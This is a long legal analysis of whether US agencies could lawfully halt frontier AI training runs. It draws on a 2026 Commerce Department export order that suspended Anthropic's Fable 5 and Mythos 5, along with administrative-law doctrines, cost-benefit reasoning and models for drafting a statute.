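Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not American citizens or permanent residents.

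The effect was much broader because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this the order's "net effect". Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Developers challenging the example rule could cite this as a recent case of a limited restriction that shut something down completely. But the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic, with more time, might have found a way to check its users' nationality and restored service to Americans, while no similar fix would let a developer comply with the example rule.

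The government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the problem as grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things.

Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but its reasoning was sound. It suspected that no developer could yet make its safeguards impossible to bypass, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise called perfect safeguards unattainable in practice. A requirement for them would resemble the example rule, except that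 it would apply at a model's release rather than at the start of training.

Commerce did not ultimately hold Anthropic to that standard. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the department allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

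DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to give the government early access to future frontier models for testing.

In principle, Commerce could bargain for a pause in training in the same way, by offering a developer permission to serve foreign customers. A developer with a large foreign business might accept. But another could refuse, give up those customers and keep training for the American market, so this would not halt training across the industry.

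### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method was not new but the breadth of the restriction was unprecedented.

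Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.
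- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It specifically mentions telling a person that an export needs a license, which helps Commerce defend its use of a letter.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members questioned the second ground. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that Commerce's letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

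Both provisions require an export. When someone in Toronto uses a model hosted in Virginia, the question and answer cross the border, but the weights stay in Virginia. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on those opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

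Commerce has two main replies. The first concerns distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model may transfer the technology. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories use distillation.

The Harvard Law Review essay has a good answer to the argument that ordinary use of a model is an export because the model could be distilled. The regulations do not treat giving object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with great effort, recover something like the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model an export.

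The other reply is that some of a model's answers, such as detailed help with building a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggested this before the letter became public. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

The critics have the stronger reading of the regulations, though Commerce's position is not absurd. Even if Commerce were right, it could control only who uses a model. It could keep foreigners from using a new model as soon as the developer released it, but the developer would not need a license to train it.

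### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had built its product around Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

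MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Neither article mentions the major questions doctrine, nor do Mayer Brown's and the Harvard Law Review's discussions of the suit, so it is unclear whether Legion raised the doctrine by name.

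It would have had plausible grounds. Commerce had never used export law this way, its own earlier advice supported the opposite reading, and the order cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government could have answered that it had only restricted two products from one company for a short time, which is a much smaller claim of power than reorganizing an industry. Legion's best response would have been that, on the government's reading, Commerce could do the same to every other AI company.

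No court decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The question may well return, since Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

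### Why export decisions are hard to challenge

Legion might have lost even if a judge had thought Commerce misread the law, because most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to "functions exercised under" the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Commerce can therefore issue export rules without public comment, and companies cannot bring the ordinary kind of lawsuit to argue that the department reasoned badly or misread its statute.

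This also limits how much *Loper Bright* can help companies. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that the decision could expose Commerce's broad readings of "national security" to more challenges. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to judges, and section 4821 exempts export cases from those instructions.

A company can still bring a constitutional claim or an ultra vires claim, which argues that the agency acted entirely outside its legal powers. Ultra vires claims are very hard to win. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that the challenger must show the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and he compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass".

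An earlier export case suggests how a court would treat a developer's challenge. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department could not restrict exports to it over alleged human-rights abuses. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit concluded that the company was unlikely to show that the department had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the Export Control Reform Act.

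The other case is closer to Anthropic's situation. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx complained that export rules forced it to stop serving some foreign customers or risk penalties, because it could not reliably check what was in its packages. A federal district court dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022. The difficulty of complying was not enough to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

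An unclear statute counts against the agency under the major questions doctrine, but it usually counts against the company in an ultra vires case, because the company must show a clear violation. The Supreme Court has not settled how courts should reconcile the two rules when a company raises the doctrine against an export control.

An agency might therefore be tempted to issue the example rule as an export regulation, even though the Act is poorly suited to it. The developers' lawyers would argue that section 4821 protects only functions exercised under the Act, and that regulating domestic training is not one of them. The government would object that any company could then avoid the restriction by alleging that Commerce had exceeded its authority. That objection is strong when the dispute is over what counts as an export, but much weaker when nothing leaves the country and no foreign person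 is involved. The developers would probably win, though less certainly than in an ordinary lawsuit.

A developer could raise the issue in one other way, by starting a training run and arguing that the rule was invalid if the government prosecuted it or sought a fine. Few companies would risk this, because individuals who willfully violate the Act can face up to 20 years in prison.

Section 4821 covers only export law. The exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act are narrower. Donohue (2026) traces several, including those for military and foreign affairs, to the original 1946 act. An agency relying on the FTC Act or the workplace safety act would have no comparable protection from review.

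### Whether national security weakens the doctrine

Kavanaugh argued for treating national security differently in a solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute over fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies. He wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. He thought Congress usually means to give presidents flexibility in those fields and states the limits when it wants them. In the tariff case, he made a similar argument about foreign affairs in a dissent that Thomas and Alito joined.

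In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act generously when it let the president transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed American hostages. But those assets plainly belonged to a foreign state, and the dispute arose abroad.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's answer in the tariff case. He saw a danger that broad emergency powers would encourage presidents to declare more emergencies. The Court had also applied the doctrine before to pandemic measures, including the eviction ban and the cancellation of student debt. On foreign affairs, he stressed that tariffs are taxes, and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. He left open whether the doctrine might apply differently to other powers that affect foreign relations.

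Roberts's opinion in the tariff case might leave room for a new order like the one against Anthropic, because the order would not be a tax and would concern foreign access to technology that an adversary could misuse. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might well review it without applying the major questions doctrine, and Roberts could join them without contradicting that opinion.

Judges have also been willing to defer to the government about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The decision gives the example rule limited support, because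 the Pentagon relied on a different statute to decide what its own supply chain should contain.

An agency could still describe the example rule as a national security measure, since foreign spies might steal a powerful model. Kavanaugh's concurrence referred to national security as well as foreign policy, so it does not clearly exclude domestic rules. But in the 1952 steel seizure case, the Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills to maintain production during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that he would give a president the widest latitude to act against the outside world, but not when the president's power was "turned inward" on an economic dispute at home.

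If a majority accepted Kavanaugh's exception, the agency would not have to show clear authorization, but it would still need a statute whose best reading covered training by American companies in the United States. The export act supports, at most, restrictions on foreign employees and users, and the emergency act requires a foreign interest in the property.

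## What a court asks if the doctrine does not apply, and whether the rule is suspended meanwhile

If the major questions doctrine does not apply, the agency would still need a statute whose best reading covers the example rule, and good reasons for adopting it. If the agency relied on a general statute that doesn't mention AI, the rule would probably fail because the statute's best reading wouldn't cover it. A new AI safety act would probably let the agency decide how strict to be, though perhaps not so strict that nobody can comply. Courts could take a year or more to settle these questions, but they could suspend the rule within weeks, which would let developers keep training until the case ended.

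### The herring boats

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began as a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing fish stocks. The law requires three groups to pay for them, and for two of those groups it caps the fee at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It has no such payment provision for Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the service required some of those boats to hire observers anyway, at up to $710 a day. It estimated that this could cut an owner's yearly returns by as much as 20 percent.

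Two appeals courts applied Chevron deference and upheld the requirement. In the D.C. Circuit, the majority found some doubt about what Congress meant, so it accepted the service's reading. The dissenting judge thought Congress had settled the matter by naming the groups that must pay and leaving out herring boats.

The Supreme Court did not resolve the herring dispute itself, because it had agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron deference. Six justices voted to end it. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that every statute has a best reading, even if judges find it hard to identify, and said of any interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

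Judges may still learn from the agency. Roberts wrote that an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An AI agency could explain to a court why the amount of computation is a rough guide to a model's abilities. It could help less with whether the word "standard" covers a halt, which depends on the act's language and structure. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how much weight a court should give such views as one of several unresolved questions.

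### Statutes that leave the judgment to the agency

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Roberts gave three examples: Congress may tell an agency to define a term, let it "fill up the details" of a program, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then works out the limits of the agency's discretion and checks whether the agency acted reasonably within them.

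One of his examples is a nuclear safety statute that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the statute leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2025), from the country's largest business lobby, cites *Batterton v. Francis*, a 1977 case about a welfare program for families with an unemployed father. Congress had told the responsible department to set the standards for what counted as "unemployment", so the Court treated the department's definition as far more than advice. But the Court also said that the department could not adopt a definition unrelated to any recognized idea of unemployment.

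A new act calling for "standards necessary for the safety" of AI has no such instruction to define a term, so the agency would have to rely on the word "necessary". It could point out that another of Roberts's examples, a Clean Air Act provision on power plants, allows regulation that the EPA finds "appropriate and necessary". Developers would answer that the flexibility there comes from "appropriate", and that a measure is "necessary" only if no milder one would work.

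The agency has the better argument on how strict to be. The act doesn't say how much risk is tolerable, so someone has to decide, and Congress gave the job of setting standards to a safety agency rather than to judges. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, observes that a statute may still delegate this kind of authority without doing so "in pellucid terms". Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing "standards that the agency judges necessary".

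### Whether a standard nobody can meet is a standard

The agency could argue that its rule is a "standard" even if no developer passes. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), a case about pollution rules for vehicle fleets, the Supreme Court adopted a dictionary definition of "standard" that included "criterion; test". Nothing in that definition requires anyone to pass, and the example rule does promise approval to any developer that makes the required showing.

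Developers would answer that Congress usually treats setting a standard and banning a product as different powers. The Consumer Product Safety Act lets a commission set safety standards for a product, but allows a ban only if the commission finds that no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. The fisheries law in *Loper Bright* lets officials "prohibit, limit, condition, or require" particular kinds of fishing gear. Since Congress listed "prohibit" separately even for fishing gear, a judge may doubt that it meant the word "standards" to include a prohibition on frontier training.

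The agency could reply that an AI safety act would make little sense if the agency had to approve dangerous training whenever the industry lacked a safe method. This argument is serious, but it does not establish a power to halt all large training runs. Without that power, the agency could still require testing, security and containment, and refuse approval to developers that did not provide them.

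If the act gave the agency only the power to set standards, most judges would probably prefer the developers' reading. The agency's chances would improve if other parts of the act implied that some training might have to stop, for example by specifying how the agency should handle applications it cannot approve.

### How Kagan ruled out the tariffs without the doctrine

An agency could lose even if the doctrine does not apply. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Kagan wrote that the government's arguments failed the normal test as well as the doctrine's stricter one.

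The part of Kagan's argument that would matter most to the example rule concerns the limits Congress wrote into its other tariff statutes. If the emergency act also allowed tariffs, a president could escape all these limits just by identifying a foreign threat. She did not believe Congress had meant to make its limits so easy to avoid.

Suppose a new AI safety act let the agency suspend a training run for 90 days after a hearing, if it found an imminent danger. If the agency could also stop every large run indefinitely by setting a strict standard, the 90-day limit would be pointless. Kagan could reject a claim to that broader power on this ground, without mentioning the major questions doctrine. An emergency power that Congress gave the agency could therefore weaken its case for a general halt.

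### When the choice of test changes the result

*Loper Bright* requires a judge to adopt the better of two readings, even if the choice is close. Under the major questions doctrine, at least as Gorsuch applies it, the agency loses if the choice is close. A judge who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the agency has read the statute correctly would uphold the rule under *Loper Bright* and strike it down under the doctrine.

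| The agency's reading of the statute | Result under *Loper Bright* alone | Result under the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly correct | Agency wins | Agency wins |
| Better than the alternative, but open to real doubt | Agency wins | Agency loses |
| Worse than the alternative | Agency loses | Agency loses |

Courts also read flexible words differently under the two tests. Under *Loper Bright*, the word "appropriate" may signal that Congress trusts the agency's judgment, but under the major questions doctrine it may be too vague to support a very large power.

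Under a general statute, the example rule would rarely survive even without the doctrine, because a law written for workplaces or exports is hard to read as covering training. Whether the doctrine applies could decide a case under a new AI safety act if the act's other provisions suggested a power to stop training but did not clearly grant it. Justice Barrett considers the doctrine a form of ordinary statutory interpretation, so for her the two tests differ little.

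### Giving reasons for a halt

An agency with the power to issue a rule must still explain it. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, partly because it expected manufacturers to choose belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI agency would likewise have to explain why it rejected obvious alternatives to a halt, such as training under containment or a less demanding limit.

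The agency would usually have to consider cost too. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the EPA had found it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate mercury from power plants and had treated cost as irrelevant to that decision. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring directly measurable benefits of $4 million to $6 million, although it expected much larger indirect benefits from cleaner air. Five justices ruled that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Kagan dissented because the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the limits, but she agreed that an agency normally may not ignore cost.

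The wording of the act could change this. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that the EPA could not consider cost when it set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". If an AI agency's act used the phrase "necessary for the safety" of AI, without "appropriate", the agency might argue that its statute was closer to the one in *Whitman*. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because an agency that refused to consider the cost of a halt would invite the objection that its power had no limits.

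The agency could make a respectable case on cost even without a reliable estimate of the danger. The White House's long-standing guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, recommends asking how large a benefit would have to be to justify the expense. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at about $13 million. A catastrophe that killed 100 million people would then count as a loss of

100 million × $13 million = $1.3 quadrillion.

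If the rule cost $2.5 billion a year, the low estimate based on canceled training runs, it would break even by reducing the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by about two in a million. At $74 billion a year, a tenth of the largest investors' planned spending, it would need a reduction of about 57 in a million. Five models, each with a yearly risk of exactly one in a million, would together pose a yearly risk of about five in a million. On this rough comparison, a rule that stopped them would be worth the low cost but not the high one.

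Developers would object that the calculation leaves out the medicines and other benefits that more capable models might bring. They would also say the agency chose the number of deaths to get the answer it wanted. The agency should therefore also publish results for smaller disasters and state which assumptions most affect the result.

### Defending one in a million

The agency would also need to say where its figure came from. It might expect 20 large models to operate for 50 years, or 1,000 model-years in all, and decide that the chance of any catastrophe over that period should stay below one in a thousand. If the yearly risk p is the same for each model and the risks are independent, then

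1 − (1 − p)^1000 ≈ 1000p, so p must be below about one in a million.

This derivation is reasoned, but developers could challenge each input. They would ask why the agency had chosen one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, and why it assumed that one model's failure would not make another's more likely. They could also ask why the rule forbids a run just above 10^27 operations but allows one just below it without approval. An agency may set a threshold, but it must give some reason for the level it chooses.

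An agency must also answer serious comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an EPA plan to reduce smog that drifted across state borders. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, and commenters had asked whether its limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. Courts later blocked the plan's use in 12 of them. The majority thought the EPA had probably not answered the commenters adequately.

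The comparable comment on the example rule would be that training will move to countries where the agency has no authority. If most of it moved, the rule might impose its full burden but prevent little of the danger. An agency could answer that American companies have the best chips and researchers, or that a delay of even two years would be valuable. If it merely noted the comment without answering it, a court would have an easy reason to reject the rule.

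Judges defer more to agencies on technical forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed for reactor licensing that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. Nobody could test that assumption over the thousands of years required. The Supreme Court accepted it and said courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

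The Court reinforced this approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a 3,600-page environmental study for covering too little of the oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about such studies if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

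An AI agency could use both cases to defend its estimates of how a model might behave, but they would help it less in defending the halt. The statute in *Seven County* only required an agency to study environmental effects before approving a project, and Kavanaugh was worried about lawsuits that delay construction. He might feel differently if the agency were the one that wanted to stop construction.

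The weakest part of the example rule is the phrase "evidence the agency accepts". A court can defer to an agency's judgment that existing tests are inadequate, but it has much less to defer to if officials cannot describe any evidence that would be adequate. The agency could improve its position by publishing examples of acceptable evidence, even if no developer could yet produce it.

### Who may sue

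A developer planning a large training run could sue because the rule would block that run, but it might prefer not to. Anthropic stayed out of its customer's lawsuit over the June export order, and other developers also sell to the government or need its cooperation.

Chip makers, cloud companies and customers could try to sue instead. They would rely on *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that required cleaner cars. The rules applied to carmakers, and the EPA argued that demand for electric cars might be just as high without the rules. Seven justices let the fuel producers sue, reasoning that rules designed to replace gasoline cars would predictably reduce sales of gasoline. May and Myers (2026) write in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* that the decision makes it easier for businesses to challenge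 rules imposed on others.

A company that sold chips for large training runs would have a strong claim under that reasoning, especially if a developer had canceled an order because of the rule. A software company would have a weaker claim if its only complaint were that it could not buy a better model next year, because nobody can say what that model would have done or whether the company would have profited from it.

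The rule would also stay open to challenge for a long time. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Court held that the usual six-year period for challenging a rule starts when the rule first injures the company that sues. Unless the AI act set a shorter deadline, a developer founded ten years after the agency issued the rule could still sue.

### Suspending the rule during the lawsuit

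Whoever sues will probably ask for a stay, which is an order suspending the rule while the case continues. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to postpone a rule's effective date to prevent irreparable harm. Judges consider four things:

1. whether the challengers are likely to win
2. whether they would suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay would seriously harm others
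4. what the public interest requires.

Developers could easily argue that the rule would cause them irreparable harm. They generally cannot recover lost profits from the government, and a court cannot restore the months they lost while foreign competitors trained better models. The agency would respond that a catastrophe is also irreparable, and that a training run allowed in March may finish before the agency wins in December. Both claims are strong, so the decision would probably depend on which side was likely to win the case, as it did in *Ohio v. EPA*.

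The Clean Power Plan is a discouraging precedent for the agency. In January 2016 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, but on February 9 the Supreme Court did so by five votes to four, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Power plants did not have to meet its first limits until 2022. The plan never took effect, and the Court did not explain what was wrong with it until *West Virginia* six years later.

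The challengers had pointed to the mercury rule in *Michigan v. EPA*. No court had suspended that rule, and most power plants had complied or arranged to comply by the time the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA. The D.C. Circuit then left the rule in force while the EPA reconsidered the cost. The EPA still obtained most of the reductions it wanted.

The challenge to the workplace vaccine rule moved faster. OSHA published the rule on November 5, 2021, and the Fifth Circuit suspended it the next day. The Sixth Circuit, which received the combined cases by lottery, lifted that order in December. On January 13, 2022, ten weeks after publication, the Supreme Court suspended the rule again, and OSHA withdrew it later that month. OSHA had estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority declined to weigh those lives against the costs to employers, writing that such choices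 belonged to elected officials. An agency that regulates AI therefore could not count on a high estimate of the danger to keep its rule in force while courts reviewed it.

Courts do not always suspend measures that turn out to be unlawful. The 2025 tariffs stayed in effect for about a year, even though several courts ruled against them, because the government got permission to keep collecting them during its appeals.

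Kavanaugh saw no need for a stay in the carbon-capture case while compliance work was still some way off, so an agency could try delaying the example rule's effective date by a year. That would make a stay less urgent, but developers could spend the year training the models that worried the agency. If the rule took effect immediately, a court would be much more likely to stay it.

Under a general statute, a stay is very likely because the agency would probably lose the case. Under a new AI safety act, a stay is more likely than not, and the agency's best chance of avoiding one would be to offer specific evidence about a planned training run and ask the court for a quick final decision. The Supreme Court's ruling on a stay would probably predict its final decision. Hickman and colleagues observe that the Court has "only rarely, if ever" reached a final decision that differed from its emergency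 order.

### How far a court's order reaches

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over the president's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. It held 6–3 that an injunction may go no further than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with such injunctions in the roughly five months before the decision and 16 new ones in the year after. It cautioned that other changes, including a drop in the number of executive orders, may explain part of the decline.

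*CASA* has so far done little to protect agency rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges have long read this as allowing them to vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that this is "the ordinary result" when regulations are unlawful. The *CASA* majority expressly left the practice alone. Lower courts have kept vacating rules for everyone since then, and Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports a ruling that courts may also suspend rules for everyone under section 705.

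This may change, because the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges have the power to vacate rules at all, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. Roberts and Kavanaugh have strongly suggested that they do, while Gorsuch has been more sympathetic to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) reports that Gorsuch doubts Congress would have put such a sweeping remedy in section 706 when, in his view, another section deals with remedies.

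A ruling for the government would matter less for the example rule than for most regulations, because only a few companies can afford a training run of 10^27 operations, and each could sue separately or join the others in one case. If one developer won an order that covered only itself, its competitors would sue within days.

The change would matter more if the only challenger were a supplier or customer. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, discusses whether vacatur would still be available to companies that a rule affects only indirectly. An order that protected only a chip maker would be useless to it if its customers still could not train models. The post points to the principle of complete relief from *CASA*, under which a court could still give a broader order if the company that sued needed one.

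The reason the agency lost could matter as much as the reach of the court's order. If the statute did not allow a halt, the court would normally vacate the rule, and the agency could not repair it. If the agency had only explained itself badly, developers could win the case and still be unable to train, because the court might send the rule back for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit did with the mercury rule.

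## How an explicit statute would have to be written

Congress could forbid frontier training directly. The major questions doctrine would then hardly apply, because no agency would be claiming a power. If Congress instead forbade training until an agency approved it, developers could still argue about how much the agency may refuse. An approval statute would probably support the example rule if it named training, required developers to prove safety, and stated that the agency must refuse approval even if that stops every large run. The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 don't go that far, although one of them would impose a pause directly.

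### When Congress imposes the ban itself

Congress itself banned one group of chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the law the EPA used to ban asbestos. Starting in 1979, Section 6(e) made it illegal to manufacture polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids that insulated electrical equipment, unless the EPA granted an exemption.

The EPA had to defend its asbestos ban in court, but it never had to justify the ban on PCBs. Instead, an environmental group sued the agency because its rules let too many uses of PCBs continue, and in 1980 the D.C. Circuit largely agreed with the group.

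A moratorium on AI training could be just as direct:

> No person may begin a training run above 10^27 operations before January 1, 2032.

Officials enforcing that sentence would count operations, inspect data centers and seek penalties. A developer might argue that its run fell below the limit, or that further training of an old model was not a new run, but it could not argue that an agency had made a decision that belonged to Congress.

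The doctrine could apply again if Congress let the agency change the ban's scope. Suppose the act allowed the agency to "modify" the threshold, and the agency cut it from 10^27 operations to 10^22. If a 10^27 run costs about $1.4 billion, a 10^22 run would cost about $14,000 on the same assumptions, so the ban would cover universities and thousands of ordinary companies. In the student-loan case, the Supreme Court read "modify" to allow only modest changes, and it would probably do so again.

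### A ban that lasts until a technology exists

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until its energy commission found that there was a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and that the federal government had approved it. In 1978 the commission found that none existed.

Utilities argued that federal nuclear law preempted California's ban on new nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court accepted that California was worried about cost, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down. The state would have lost if it had been regulating radiation safety, because Congress had reserved that subject for the federal government. The ban was still in force in 2025, and the country still had no permanent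 site for the waste.

Federal regulators lacked the same evidence but kept issuing licenses. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused an environmental group's request to stop licensing reactors until someone showed that waste disposal was safe. The next year a federal appeals court agreed that Congress had not required the commission to wait. California's commission had to wait because the state legislature had written that condition into the law.

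Congress could write the same kind of condition for AI by forbidding large training runs until a developer meets the one-in-a-million standard. The statute would have to say which official decides whether a developer has met it. That official could lift the ban but not impose one, a power much easier to defend under the major questions doctrine. The nondelegation doctrine might still limit how vague the condition could be. Drafters who want only a pause should also add an end date, because California's condition has lasted about half a century.

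### Naming AI without authorizing a halt

A law can regulate frontier AI in detail without giving the agency the power to stop training. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists terms the bill would define, including "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

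If Congress passed provisions like these, it would clearly have considered frontier AI. But a duty to address a risk assumes that the company will continue the work that creates it. An agency that read "address" to mean "stop until you can prove there is no risk" would face a problem similar to the FDA's in 2000, when the Supreme Court held that Congress's tobacco laws all assumed that sales would continue.

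Some industry lawyers go further and argue that vague wording in an act can invalidate even rules that plainly concern the act's subject. In *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate “Major Questions Doctrine”*, the technology trade group NetChoice criticized a draft privacy law that would have required the FTC to explain what "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" companies should follow. NetChoice thought "reasonable" was probably too vague for such an important subject.

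That goes too far, since Congress would have plainly authorized the FTC to act on privacy, and under *Loper Bright* the word "reasonable" is a sign that Congress wanted the agency to use its judgment. NetChoice would have a good case if the FTC used "reasonable" to stop companies from collecting personal data at all. An AI act that required "reasonable precautions" in training would have the same weakness if an agency tried to use it to halt training.

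### What existing approval laws contain

Under the drug law of 1938, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA must refuse if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe", so missing evidence is enough for a refusal. An AI agency would need a similar instruction, because it would usually refuse for lack of evidence rather than because it had proved a danger.

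Drug law also treats testing separately from sale. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan and may start after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. If Congress required approval only to release an AI model, an agency enforcing that requirement could not assume that it also had authority over training.

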